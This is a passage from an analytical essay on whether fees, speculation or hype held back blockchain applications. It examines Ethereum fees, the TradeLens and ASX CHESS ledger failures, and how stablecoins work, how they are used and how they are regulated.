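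Users also paid for failed transactions. The network charges for computation even if a transaction does not go through, for instance because the user set the gas limit too low. About 5.6% of token transactions and 2.7% of other smart-contract transactions failed, together costing users $88.5 million in fees. New users are presumably more likely to make such mistakes, and losing a few dollars in fees matters most to people sending small amounts.

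Cong and colleagues also found that when the network became congested, gas prices rose more steeply for token transactions than for simple transfers. They think token traders are in a hurry because prices may move against them, and therefore probably crowd out other users. Cong and colleagues used different methods and a longer period than Halaburda and Obermeier, but their results agree.

The fee reform of August 2021 helped a little. Smaller and less active users made more transactions afterwards, relative to large ones. But the researchers could observe only accounts, and one rich person may own dozens of small ones, so the increase does not prove that poorer people were joining.

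### What happened when fees fell

If fees had been holding back useful applications, those applications should have grown once fees fell. Two changes made this test possible.

Developers built secondary networks, often called layer 2s, which process transactions on their own computers and post a compressed record to Ethereum, so thousands of users can share the cost of one entry. In March 2024 an upgrade called Dencun gave these networks a separate, cheaper space for data, which nodes delete after about 18 days. Typical fees on the larger secondary networks fell by around 90% or more within days, often to a few cents or less. Using these networks requires more trust than using Ethereum directly, because many rely on one company to put transactions in order.

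Fees on Ethereum itself also fell. Much of the traffic had moved, and during 2025 the network's operators doubled the capacity of a block from 30 million units of gas to 60 million. The gas price was often around 1 gwei that year. With ether at $3,000, a simple transfer cost about 6 cents and a simple move in a game about 30 cents.

Games did grow at first. DappRadar, a site that tracked applications on many blockchains, counted well under 2 million active gaming wallets a day at the start of 2024 and about 7 million at the end of the year. By the third quarter of 2025, the count had fallen below 5 million, although fees were still low. DappRadar closed that November because it could not cover its costs. The wallet counts also overstate the number of players, since one person can run hundreds of wallets, and many people did so to collect the free tokens that games gave to early users.

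Such rewards had already drawn people to an earlier game, Axie Infinity, in which players breed and fight cartoon monsters. In 2021 its makers moved it from Ethereum to their own network, which had almost no fees. That autumn it reached more than 2 million daily players, many of them in the Philippines, who were playing to earn tokens they could sell. Low fees had made the game possible, but most of the players had come for the income and left when the price of the tokens collapsed.

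Social applications did no better. Farcaster, a Twitter-like social network that kept users' identities on a blockchain, was among the most promising. In December 2025, its co-founder Dan Romero said that more than four years of putting the social network first had not worked, and that the company would focus on its wallet for holding and trading tokens.

Trading, meanwhile, grew on networks with low fees. On Solana, a rival blockchain with fees of a fraction of a cent, a site called Pump.fun opened in January 2024 and let anybody create a memecoin in minutes. Users had created several million by early 2025. Polymarket, where people bet on elections and other events, also became popular in 2024 on a low-fee network. On some leading secondary networks, bots searching for small price differences were using more than half of the gas in early 2025, according to Flashbots, a research company that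 studies such bots. Each attempt cost so little that the bots could send huge numbers of transactions that did nothing.

So far, the results fit the sceptics' view best, because fees fell but traders and bots took most of the new space. The hope-of-profit explanation also fits well, since the games that attracted crowds usually paid their players. If it is right, other uses may eventually follow finance, as Dixon still expects, and about two years of evidence since the upgrade is too little to rule that out.

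High fees do not explain why blockchain games attracted so few people in 2018 and 2019, when fees were still low. Supporters of the crowding-out explanation can reasonably argue, however, that high fees did lasting damage. Developers whose games failed in 2020 may have moved to other work, and low fees do not bring them back or repair the reputation of blockchain games. Users also face the new obstacle of choosing between dozens of secondary networks and moving their tokens between them.

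## TradeLens and the Australian exchange: ledgers without a traded token

Permissioned ledgers usually have no token to bet on, so they offer a way to test whether speculation kept blockchains from being useful. Two of the most ambitious failed within two weeks of each other. On 17 November 2022, the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) halted work on a ledger for settling share trades. On 29 November, the shipping company Maersk and its partner IBM announced the end of TradeLens, a ledger for tracking containers and sharing shipping documents.

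### How a shipment moved through TradeLens

In 2014 Maersk followed a refrigerated shipment from East Africa to Europe and found that nearly 30 people and organisations handled it, exchanging more than 200 messages. Many of the documents were on paper, and one missing form could leave a container waiting at a port. Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens in August 2018 to give everyone involved in a shipment the same up-to-date record.

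A shipment of coffee from Brazil to Barcelona might have gone like this:

1. The exporter books space on a ship, usually through a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others. The shipping line's computers open a record for the container and list the companies involved.
2. The exporter adds the packing list and the invoice. The shipping line adds the bill of lading, which is a receipt for the cargo and often gives its holder the right to collect it. TradeLens keeps the files off the ledger and records only a hash of each, which lets readers check that nobody has changed a file.
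3. Terminals and the shipping line report events, such as a crane loading the container onto the ship.
4. While the ship is at sea, the port of Barcelona can see which containers are coming. Customs officers can read the documents without asking the importer for them.
5. Portic, the port's own data network, reports when customs clears the container and when the importer receives it.

Jaume Bagot of Barcelona's port authority described the port's side of this exchange in *The closure of TradeLens*, an article in the port's online magazine, PierNext.

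TradeLens ran on Hyperledger Fabric, free software for building permissioned ledgers. Each shipping line had its own channel, a separate ledger that only approved members could read. A company's role in a shipment determined which details it could see.

### Who joined and who stayed away

Zim, CMA CGM, MSC, Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express, all competitors of Maersk, signed up for TradeLens between April and July 2019 (FreightWaves, *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*). Connecting their computers took much longer. CMA CGM and MSC finished in October 2020, when TradeLens could offer data on nearly half of the world's ocean container cargo (IBM, *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers*, 2020). IBM announced in June 2021 that Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express were connected (IBM, 2021). For most of its first three years, TradeLens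 therefore had large gaps in the data it was trying to sell.

The shipping lines had good reason to hesitate, because their records would show Maersk which customers to approach, on which routes, and how often those customers shipped. In 2018 Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive, Rolf Habben Jansen, said that the system might work technically but needed to belong to the industry, not just to Maersk and IBM. Andrés Garrido, who runs a blockchain start-up for logistics, told PierNext that MSC and CMA CGM joined only after Maersk changed how it governed the platform and made clear that it would not see their commercial data. MSC and CMA CGM also agreed to run their own nodes.

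Freight forwarders were harder to win over. They earn their living as intermediaries between exporters and shipping lines, and several told Garrido they suspected that Maersk wanted to cut them out. Exporters and importers would have gained most from knowing where their goods were, but Javier Gallardo, Portic's director, said customers would not pay so much extra to trace their cargo. He also said terminals and forwarders got little in return for supplying data. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Garrido's company sells a narrower product and Gallardo favoured a rival scheme to link ports' existing networks. But their explanation fits the membership, which The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* (2022) put at more than 300, including shipping lines, ports, inland depots and customs authorities.

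When it announced the closure, Maersk (2022) said that the platform worked but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration" and could not meet its financial targets as an independent business. ABI Research's *IBM and Maersk’s TradeLens Platform Discontinuation Points toward a Need for Greater* (2023) notes that Maersk was having record years because of high freight rates, yet chose not to carry the cost alone. Maersk blamed the rest of the industry, but a lower price or a different owner might have persuaded more companies to join.

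### Which functions needed a blockchain

TradeLens had many members who did not fully trust each other, which is when a shared ledger is most likely to offer something a database can't. Even so, conventional tools could have done most of what TradeLens did.

| Function | What the ledger added | Conventional substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking containers | Little, since a port can report a false event to any system | A shared database with standard messages |
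| Sharing documents | Proof that nobody had altered a file | Digital signatures and timestamps |
| Keeping rivals' data apart | Separate channels, some on rivals' own computers | A neutral operator with audited access rules |
| Transferring an electronic bill of lading | Protection against two people claiming the same cargo | A central registry |

The bill of lading is the strongest case for a blockchain, because only one person at a time may hold the right to collect the cargo. Gallardo thought TradeLens should have concentrated on it, although connecting everyone would have cost even more. But a company called Bolero had been transferring electronic bills of lading through a central registry since 1999.

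Shipping lines had also found a conventional answer to the ownership problem. Around 2000, several of them, including Maersk, MSC, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, set up a jointly owned website called INTTRA, where customers could book space on any of their ships. It became one of the industry's main booking systems. Although INTTRA ran on an ordinary database, the owners could trust it because they all owned a share.

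Gallardo suspected that older technology could have provided the same service for less. That seems likely for tracking and most documents, but Maersk's rivals would have been just as suspicious of a cheaper database that Maersk owned. The blockchain eased one worry by letting rivals keep their data on separate channels, but people still had to decide who would own the business, set its prices and keep the profits.

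### What the Australian system does

ASX runs CHESS, the Clearing House Electronic Subregister System, which brokers in Australian shares have to use. Because ASX did not have to persuade anybody to join, its blockchain project is a better test of the technology itself than TradeLens.

CHESS settles a trade two business days after the brokers agree it, by moving the shares one way and the money the other. Before then, it records what each broker owes and offsets the obligations against each other. A broker that has bought 1,000 shares in a company for one client and sold 600 for another needs to receive only 400. CHESS also keeps a register of who owns which shares.

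The system dates from about 1994, and its programs are in COBOL, a language that few young programmers learn. According to Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*, ASX wanted to keep the existing functions, add some that customers had requested, and modernise the hardware, security and code. It also planned to let customers connect through the ledger if they wished. A broker could then run a node with a live copy of its own records, instead of exchanging messages with ASX and checking afterwards that their records matched.

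Only that last feature needed a distributed ledger, and some customers distrusted it. Helen Bird and William Klein, of Swinburne Law School, told the Parliament of Australia that a customer lobby group had accused ASX of designing the system mainly for its own benefit. Customers feared that ASX would use it to take over services they sold, and freight forwarders had a similar fear about Maersk.

### The repeated delays

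In January 2016 ASX chose Digital Asset, an American start-up, to build a prototype, and in December 2017 it confirmed that a ledger would replace CHESS. ASX then repeatedly postponed the start date.

| Date of announcement | Planned start | Reasons ASX gave |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | April 2021 | |
| 25 March 2020 | Under review | The pandemic, customers' requests, and ASX's own preparations |
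| 28 October 2020 | April 2023 | Extra functions, more testing, and a need for greater capacity |
| 28 March 2022 | April 2023 "strongly" in doubt | Late software |
| 11 May 2022 | None | Too little time left for customers to test |
| 3 August 2022 | None | More work needed on capacity and resilience |
| 17 November 2022 | Project halted | Problems with design, management and delivery |

ASX needed more capacity partly because record trading in March 2020 exceeded anything it had planned for. It had to redesign how the new system would add up and settle trades while customers were already building software to connect to it.

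By the end of 2021 ASX knew the project was in trouble. A judge later set out the details in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (Markovic, 2026). In early December, Digital Asset proposed to deliver the complete, full-speed software in November 2022, only five months before the planned start. ASX rejected the proposal, and on 21 December its steering group rated the project "red", the worst of three ratings. On 10 February 2022 ASX nevertheless told the market that the project was "progressing well". The next day, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the exchange, assured a parliamentary committee that the technology had "actually been built". Six weeks later ASX warned of another delay.

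### What Accenture found

ASX hired the consultancy Accenture in September 2022 to review the software. Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) reports that Digital Asset had delivered 63% of the planned scope for testing. Planned repairs would affect about 45% of the functions it had already delivered. In tests, settlement runs of more than 100,000 transactions failed because of faulty data or timeouts.

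Part of the problem was that the ledger was slow to record each change. An update travelled from the main application to a node, then to the ledger, and back. Meanwhile, another transaction might start changing the same record, such as one broker's holding of one company's shares. Only the first to finish could succeed, because the others were then based on an out-of-date balance and had to be retried.

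If a round trip takes half a second and 1,000 trades affect the same holding, processing them one after another takes more than eight minutes. A conventional database that needs five milliseconds for each trade would finish in five seconds. These times are illustrative, not Accenture's measurements. Digital Asset tried to save time by grouping transactions into batches, but the ledger limited batch size. If part of a batch failed, staff might have to repair the records by hand.

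Accenture also questioned what the ledger was for. A shared procedure for agreeing on the record is useful when no member may decide for the others. Here, Accenture wrote, "ASX is the central source of truth and final arbiter of outcomes". Customers would receive only snapshots of the data, so they gained little from having the ledger do nearly every calculation. ASX used the ledger mainly to protect against breakdowns, which Accenture thought made the system needlessly complicated. The delays came partly from designing the system so that ASX could later give customers their own nodes.

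This strongly supports the sceptics, but Accenture did not blame the technology alone. It judged the code high quality and found that the new programs did the same work as the old ones in about half as many lines. It also found that ASX and Digital Asset kept separate records of progress and risk, disagreed about what was in the contract, and had requirements that sometimes contradicted each other. Digital Asset replied that large projects are extremely complex whatever the technology, and pointed to dozens of other customers. However, Accenture executive Jonathan Hicks later told a parliamentary committee that the ledger and its smart contracts had limited the system's speed and capacity, according to iTnews' *ASX concedes it must "lift transparency" on core replacement*.

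Bird and Klein thought the trouble started earlier, because ASX never decided whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or something more ambitious. They noted that ASX kept changing the design after building began, and that before 2022 no director had experience of a digital transformation project. ASX replied that it had consulted the industry for two years, and that customers had rejected a like-for-like replacement.

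### What the failure cost and what replaced the plan

ASX wrote off A$245–255 million before tax, the money it had spent on the software and recorded as an asset. Its customers lost money too. The share registry Computershare put more than 60 people on the project for over five years, at a cost of A$15–20 million. A third of the stockbrokers' association's members answered a survey about their costs and reported a total of A$69 million. A rival exchange, NSXA, estimated the whole industry's costs at more than A$100 million, which may overlap with these figures. ASX has since committed up to A$70 million to support customers through the new project.

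iTnews' *ASX hasn't given up on blockchain* reported in mid-2023 that ASX was still considering a distributed ledger as one of four options for the new system. That November ASX chose a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services, which it is installing in two stages. The clearing stage, which works out what brokers owe each other, went live on 20 April 2026, according to ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026). Settlement and the share register should follow in 2029, according to *MIU* (2026), ASIC's markets newsletter.

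The new timetable counts in Digital Asset's favour, because even with a ready-made product and no ledger, ASX expects to need about six years to replace CHESS. Large software projects often go badly wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 of them in 2011 and found that one in six overran its budget, by 200% on average. But the conventional system has passed its first stage, which the ledger never did.

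ASIC sued ASX in August 2024 over the "progressing well" statement, and ASX admitted in June 2026 that the statement was misleading. The Federal Court ordered ASX on 3 July to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million and A$3 million of ASIC's costs. ASIC accepted that ASX had not meant to mislead anybody.

In a separate review, *Inquiry into ASX Group*, Whitfield, Holman and Debelle (2026) concluded that the ledger had put ASX "further behind" and that ASX had for years favoured short-term financial results over spending on systems and staff. The previous December, ASX had agreed to a capital charge of A$150 million, which requires it to hold extra money in reserve while it makes repairs. ASX also had serious failures unrelated to blockchain, so its management probably deserves a good share of the blame for this one.

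### How often blockchain projects survive

Two famous failures do not show how often such projects fail. The most quoted figure is that only 8% of more than 80,000 blockchain projects were still active, and that the average project lasted 1.22 years. People usually attribute it to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Bitcoinist traces it to a talk by He Baohong, a director there, at a trade fair in May 2018. China Money Network's *Chinese Official Says Blockchain Projects Globally Had Average Life Span Of 1.22* (2018) reports the same numbers.

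They almost certainly came from the consultancy Deloitte, whose *Evolution of blockchain technology*, based on data from October 2017, counted 86,034 projects on GitHub, of which 8% were active, with an average life of 1.22 years. The two counts are probably the same, and people usually misunderstand what it measures.

Deloitte searched for projects with blockchain-related keywords. Most belonged to individuals, and the typical project had one contributor. Many were experiments or copies of other people's code. Among projects belonging to companies, research centres and other organisations, 15% were active, meaning that somebody had updated them in the previous six months.

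The average life is also misleading because the field was so young. Nearly 27,000 of the projects had started in 2016, so none of those could have lasted two years by October 2017.

Deloitte's most useful comparison is with GitHub as a whole, where about 90% of projects become idle and the average life is about a year. By that measure, blockchain projects were roughly as short-lived as other open-source software. We can learn very little about corporate ledgers from this result, since companies often keep their code private and a program can work well and still attract too few customers, as TradeLens did.

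The evidence on corporate projects is looser. In 2019 Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, said most were "stuck in experimentation mode", and Gartner did not expect the technology to be fully ready for large-scale business use until 2028 (Forkast's *China Blockchain Report 2019-2020* (2019)). Litan was describing pilots that had not yet led to anything, so her remark doesn't show how many systems companies launched and later closed.

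### Permissioned ledgers that lasted

Some permissioned ledgers have done much better. In 2021 the financial-technology company Broadridge opened one for repos, deals in which a bank borrows money by selling bonds and promising to buy them back, often the next day. By late 2025 the ledger was handling an average of more than $300 billion of repos a day. It uses Daml, the programming language that Digital Asset created and ASX had chosen, so Daml can evidently support a large financial system when the task suits it.

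In Italy, about 100 banks adopted a ledger called Spunta in 2020 to check that their records of payments to each other match. They had previously sorted out discrepancies by phone and email, often weeks later. In shipping, the Global Shipping Business Network outlived TradeLens. It has the support of the Chinese line COSCO, Hapag-Lloyd and several large port operators. Garrido told PierNext that the network had launched more specific products and covered less ground than TradeLens. Garrido also attributed its membership partly to the Chinese government's backing, an advantage unrelated to the quality of the software.

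All three do a narrow job for companies that already deal with each other, and their members can benefit before the whole industry joins. A bank can even use Broadridge's ledger for repos between its own departments. TradeLens was of little use to an importer whose shipping line or port had not joined. Broadridge could also add the ledger to services its customers were already paying for.

Three successes are too few to establish a rule, and a project that survives may not need its blockchain. Broadridge runs its platform for its customers, so a conventional database might have done much of the same work. Still, the examples are evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that nobody outside the token markets would choose to keep using a ledger. Most of the successes are in finance, where the asset itself is an entry in a record, so the ledger does not depend on a supplier labelling a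 crate correctly.

### Hype without a token

People who blame hype can still argue that it did harm where nobody was trading a token, and ASX provides the best evidence. ASX's *Response to Question on Notice*, its written answer to a parliamentary committee, describes how it chose Digital Asset without a traditional tender. ASX noted that more than 400 organisations were interested in distributed ledgers, met seven possible partners and asked two finalists to build demonstrations using their ledgers. Price was not a deciding factor. This process could identify the best supplier of a ledger, but by that stage ASX was not comparing ledgers with an ordinary database.

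ASX also bought a stake in Digital Asset in 2016, and ASX's deputy chief executive, Peter Hiom, sat on Digital Asset's board, according to DigFin. Another ASX response records that a committee chair later asked whether ASX had made its stake clear enough when it announced the choice of technology. There was no token, but ASX stood to gain if Digital Asset's valuation rose, and using the company's software in a national stock exchange was excellent publicity. That gave ASX a financial reason to believe in the technology, though the stake was small compared with what ASX later wrote off.

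The token mania itself is hard to blame, given the dates. ASX picked Digital Asset in January 2016, when a bitcoin cost about $400, and Garrido dates the beginnings of TradeLens to the same year. Banks and technology companies were excited about ledgers well before the public rushed into initial coin offerings. ASX made its final decision in December 2017, the month bitcoin peaked, but by then it had spent almost two years on the prototype.

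The main reason to blame hype for TradeLens's failure is the project's scope. Garrido thought its goals were "extremely ambitious", because it tried to digitise everything at once while smaller companies were solving one problem at a time. Enthusiasm for blockchain may have encouraged that ambition, but Maersk and IBM also had ordinary commercial reasons to want a system that covered the whole industry.

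The Australian project crowded out useful work even though no speculators were involved. Yanco, an ASIC official, told the parliamentary committee that brokers had to plan major computing changes a year or two ahead and that ASX had changed the launch date four times. While brokers prepared for a ledger that never launched, they put off other improvements, including one ASIC had requested that would let them move their trading to another exchange if ASX broke down.

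## Stablecoins: an application that grew out of trading

Stablecoins are the most widely used application of open blockchains apart from trading. On 27 November 2026 they were worth a total of $283.62 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026). Almost all stablecoins represent one US dollar, so people don't generally buy them hoping the price will rise. But traders were the first customers and are still the largest, which makes stablecoins a good test of whether speculation hinders useful applications or helps to pay for them.

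### Why bitcoin failed as everyday money

Bitcoin's inventor described it as electronic cash, and for a few years some shops treated it that way. The online games shop Steam began accepting it in 2016. BitPay, which processed the payments, hoped to reach people in China, Brazil and India who had no credit card. Steam stopped accepting bitcoin on 6 December 2017, citing "high fees and volatility" (Vanian, 2017, *Bitcoin*, Fortune). The transaction fee, which customers had to pay, had risen from 20 cents to $20.

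Each problem made the other worse. Steam could guarantee a price in bitcoin only for a short time. If a customer sent $30 in bitcoin for a game and bitcoin fell 10% before the payment went through, the customer would owe another $3 and have to pay a $20 fee to send it. Refunding the original payment would also cost about $20.

Bitcoin, like Ethereum, auctions its limited block space, so in December 2017 people buying games with bitcoin were bidding against traders at the top of a boom. This was a clear case of speculation crowding out practical use. Bitcoin's fees later fell to a dollar or two for long periods, but shoppers did not return in large numbers. The price was still volatile. A shop that accepted bitcoin at its October 2025 peak and kept it had lost about 52% by late November 2026. Customers who expect the price to rise also have a reason to spend their dollars first.

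El Salvador tried to solve the problem by making bitcoin legal tender in September 2021. The government gave $30 in bitcoin to anyone who downloaded its app. Few people kept using bitcoin after spending the gift, and in January 2025 the legislature stopped requiring shops to accept it.

### How a stablecoin stays near one dollar

A reserve-backed stablecoin has a company behind it, the issuer, which promises to exchange each token for a dollar. The two largest are Tether, issued by a company of the same name, and USD Coin (USDC), issued by the American company Circle. The tokens work like this:

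1. A trading firm with an account at the issuer sends it $10 million by bank transfer.
2. The issuer creates 10 million tokens on a blockchain and sends them to the firm.
3. The issuer puts the $10 million into its reserves, mostly short-term US government debt (Treasury bills), overnight loans secured on such debt, and bank deposits.
4. The firm sells the tokens on exchanges. From then on people can pass them around without asking the issuer.
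5. When a firm sends tokens back, the issuer destroys them and pays out dollars.

*The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (Aldasoro, Frost and Ito, 2026) notes that the largest issuers deal directly with only a small group of firms. Everyone else has to buy and sell on exchanges, where the price can drift from a dollar. The firms profit from trades that push it back. If the token falls to 99 cents, a firm can buy 10 million for $9.9 million, redeem them for $10 million, and make $100,000 before costs. Its buying pushes the price up. If the token rises to $1.01, the firm can buy new tokens from the issuer for a dollar each and sell them, which pushes the price down.

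The issuer keeps the interest on the reserves and passes none of it to token holders. At 4%, the $10 million above earns $400,000 a year. Circle made about 99% of its $1.68 billion revenue in 2024 this way, and paid more than half of it to partners that distributed the token, chiefly the exchange Coinbase. Unlike TradeLens and most token projects, stablecoin issuers can therefore earn money from users without a membership fee or a rising token price.

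The trading firms will buy a cheap token only if they expect the issuer to pay. In March 2023 Circle had $3.3 billion, about 8% of USDC's reserves, in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Banks were closed for the weekend, so nobody could redeem USDC, and its price fell below 88 cents. It recovered after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Two other stablecoins, Dai and Frax, also fell because USDC was part of their backing.

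Tether's reserves have a worse history. In 2021 an American regulator found that Tether had enough dollars to back its tokens on only about 28% of the days the regulator checked between 2016 and 2018. Aldasoro and colleagues say that Tether now holds a large share of its reserves in Treasury bills, but that it also holds volatile assets such as other cryptocurrencies. As of May 2026, Tether had not published audited accounts, only statements that an accounting firm had reviewed.

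### From trading chips to savings, remittances and invoices

Tether started in October 2014, a few months after BitUSD, the first stablecoin. Many banks at the time refused to serve cryptocurrency exchanges, and an ordinary bank transfer could take days. With Tether, an exchange could offer prices in dollars without holding dollars in a bank for its customers. A trader who saw bitcoin selling for $600 on one exchange and $610 on another could move money between them within an hour, on any day of the week. Traders also kept their money in Tether between bets.

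Trading is still the main use of stablecoins, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. But traders had created a digital dollar that anyone with a phone could hold, and people began using it for other purposes. In countries with high inflation or unstable exchange rates, some savers bought stablecoins instead of dollars from a bank or a street dealer. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that more than $400 billion in stablecoins crossed borders in 2024, and found that more moved between countries with those problems.

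Governments have trouble stopping this. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, reports that people hold fewer foreign-currency deposits in countries where banks need approval to offer them. Yet according to the BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), about as much money flows into stablecoins in countries that restrict their cross-border use as in countries that don't. Access to stablecoins benefits savers whose currency is collapsing, but it makes it harder for central banks to keep money in the country.

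Stablecoins help less with remittances, the money migrants send home, than promoters suggest. The sender buys stablecoins with local currency and transfers them within minutes, and the recipient sells them for another local currency. The IDB, a development bank for Latin America and the Caribbean, points out that most of the cost comes from exchange rates and the fees for getting cash, in the first and last steps. Making the transfer itself almost free does little to reduce those costs.

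Italy's central bank tested this by sending USDC between Italy and countries including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. It found no systematic cost advantage, according to Global Finance's *Stablecoin Remittances Face Reality Check in Banca d'Italia Study*. USDC was cheaper than the money-transfer company Wise on three routes and more expensive on four. Sending money from Italy to Brazil cost 2.70% with USDC and 2.20% with Wise. Speed depended on local banks. Payment Expert (2026) reports that money arrived in under 20 minutes where both countries had instant bank payments, but took one to two business days in South Africa, which relied on standard transfers.

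Wise is a demanding comparison because many migrants still use more expensive services. *The cost of stablecoins as settlement token* (Duca-Radu and Ferrari-Minesso, European Central Bank, 2026) found that stablecoin transfers cost less than existing cross-border systems but significantly more than fast domestic ones. It also warned that, with current technology, the cost could rise sharply if stablecoins carried as many payments as those domestic systems.

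A company that owes a foreign supplier money on a Saturday can pay at once in stablecoins, without keeping spare cash in several countries or waiting for a chain of banks to open. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* estimates that stablecoin payments between businesses came to $226 billion in 2025, more than all other kinds combined.

### How much of the volume is payments

Promoters often compare stablecoins with Visa by adding up every transfer on the blockchain. Rolfe's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* reports that Visa's tracking service recorded $4.6 trillion in transfers in one recent 30-day period. After Visa filtered out bots, transfers within exchanges and similar activity, $1.1 trillion was left, and much of that was trading.

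A blockchain records that tokens moved, but not why. A trader might deposit $1 million of stablecoins on an exchange, which moves them to secure storage, moves them back a week later, and returns them to the trader. These four transfers add $4 million to the volume, though nobody has bought anything. Bots inflate the volume much faster, because one bot can send the same money through several smart contracts in a single transaction and repeat this in the next block.

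*Stablecoin Payments* (Batra, Zevin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the data firm Allium, tried to sort stablecoin transfers from 2025 by purpose. It used the size and timing of transfers, how many other wallets each wallet dealt with, and whether the money soon came back.

| Kind of transfer | Value in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Bots and internal transfers | about $50 trillion | 81% |
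| Intermediate steps within one transaction | $7.5 trillion | 12% |
| Investment and trading between private wallets | $1.5 trillion | 2.4% |
| Transfers into, out of and within exchanges | $1.2 trillion | 1.9% |
| Unclear | $0.95 trillion | 1.5% |
| Payments between different people or companies | $0.35–0.55 trillion | 0.6–0.9% |

McKinsey, working with another data firm, Artemis, estimated that stablecoin payments totaled $390 billion in 2025. That was about 1% of the initial $35 trillion in raw volume, and 0.02% of the world's payments. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* divides the $390 billion into $226 billion between businesses, $77 billion between individuals, $76 billion from consumers to businesses, and $11 billion from businesses to consumers.

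The two estimates of the total are close, so "a few hundred billion dollars" is probably right, but the growth figures are far apart. McKinsey estimates that payments between businesses rose 733% in a year, whereas Batra and colleagues estimate about 65%. Both teams had to guess the purpose of each transfer from patterns, and a small change in their rules could move many transfers from one category to another. Batra and colleagues also left out any wallet with more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million of volume in a month, because it might be a bot. That rule could also exclude a busy payroll company, so their total may be too low.

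The location of the payments is also uncertain. McKinsey traces $245 billion to Asia, mainly Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and less than $1 billion each to Latin America and Africa. Aldasoro and colleagues, who count all cross-border flows, find that relative to the size of their economies, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East use stablecoins more than Asia does. Part of the gap arises because this broader count includes saving and trading as well as payments. Even so, less than $1 billion for all of Latin America is hard to reconcile with the claim that stablecoins already carry a large share of its remittances.

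Trading is even more dominant than the table suggests, because exchanges settle most trades in their own records, not on a blockchain. Batra and colleagues cite a count of $25 trillion in ordinary trades and $75 trillion in derivatives on centralised exchanges over a year, though some of these trades did not involve stablecoins.

The number of users is also hard to establish. EconoTimes reports 63.9 million monthly active addresses in late November 2026, but one person can have several addresses, and thousands of an exchange's customers may share one. Still, the figure is weak evidence that blockchains already have the hundreds of millions of users Dixon thinks are needed before other applications can take off.

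Most stablecoin payments have also been made on blockchains other than Ethereum, which has a history of high fees. Batra and colleagues found that Tron, a cheaper and more centralised blockchain, carried about 74% of stablecoin payments in January 2025 and 60% by the end of the year. Larger and more regulated companies, which made up a growing part of the market, tended to prefer other networks.

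### Tokenised funds and securities

Some financial firms have put other assets on blockchains in the same way. A tokenised fund holds ordinary Treasury bills and records its investors' shares as tokens. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, opened one in March 2024. Unlike a stablecoin, such a fund pays its interest to investors. Traders can also pledge the shares as security for a loan at any hour.

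At the end of 2025, tokenised funds holding US government debt were worth roughly $9 billion, compared with nearly $8 trillion in ordinary American money-market funds. Tokenised company shares were worth less than $1 billion. McKinsey estimates that people used stablecoins to settle only about $8 billion of securities and fund transactions a year. The BIS notes that tokenised government-debt funds usually admit only approved investors and that their shares are hard to sell quickly. Much of the demand for these funds comes from people already in the token markets who want to earn interest between trades. Stablecoins also started out serving traders, as did many products that never found other customers.

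### Libra, TerraUSD and FTX

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin that a group of companies would run from Switzerland. Bank deposits and government debt in several currencies would back it, and Facebook could offer it to more than two billion people. Politicians and central bankers feared that a private company would control a world currency. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard left the group within four months. The remaining members planned single-currency tokens instead and renamed the project Diem, but American regulators still would not let it proceed. Diem sold its technology in January 2022 without issuing any tokens to the public.

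Libra is good evidence that governments blocked at least one application with a real chance of mass use. But it does not support the narrower argument about securities law, because the objections were mainly about banking, money laundering and monetary policy, and a clearer test of which tokens are securities would not have answered them.

TerraUSD, by contrast, failed because almost nobody restrained it. It had almost no dollar reserves. Instead, a smart contract was programmed to exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of another token, Luna, creating as much new Luna as necessary. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, and sell the Luna.

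The arrangement worked only while people wanted Luna. With Luna at $80, redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD creates 12.5 million new Luna. At $1 it creates 1 billion, and at one cent, 100 billion. In May 2022 large holders began to sell TerraUSD. The new Luna drove down Luna's price, so the next redemptions created even more of it, and both tokens were almost worthless within about a week. TerraUSD had reached $18 billion largely because a lending service tied to the project paid depositors about 20% a year, more than it earned from borrowers. The project's founder, Do Kwon, later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

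Tether briefly slipped below a dollar during the panic, but it kept redeeming tokens and recovered. The contrast helped settle an argument about design, and most new laws focus on stablecoins with real reserves.

Six months later, in November 2022, FTX, one of the largest exchanges, collapsed. It had secretly lent billions of dollars of its customers' money to its sister firm, Alameda Research, and could not pay customers when they rushed to withdraw. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. The blockchains kept working throughout, because FTX had kept its customers' balances in a private database that outsiders could not check. Most people had left their coins with a company because they found that easier than looking after their own keys.

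Stablecoins came through the collapse fairly well. Tether's supply fell by $3.2 billion afterward, according to EconoTimes' *Stablecoin Market Totals About $290 Billion as Tether USDt Loses $6.6 Billion* (2026). That was under 5% of the total at the time, and the issuer paid out while the token held its price.

### Did growth follow the law?

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first American federal law on stablecoins, on 18 July 2025. Issuers must back every token with a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, insured bank deposits or short-term Treasury bills. They must also publish their redemption terms and fees. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserves. Issuers must not pay interest to holders, though the BIS notes that other companies, such as exchanges, may be able to.

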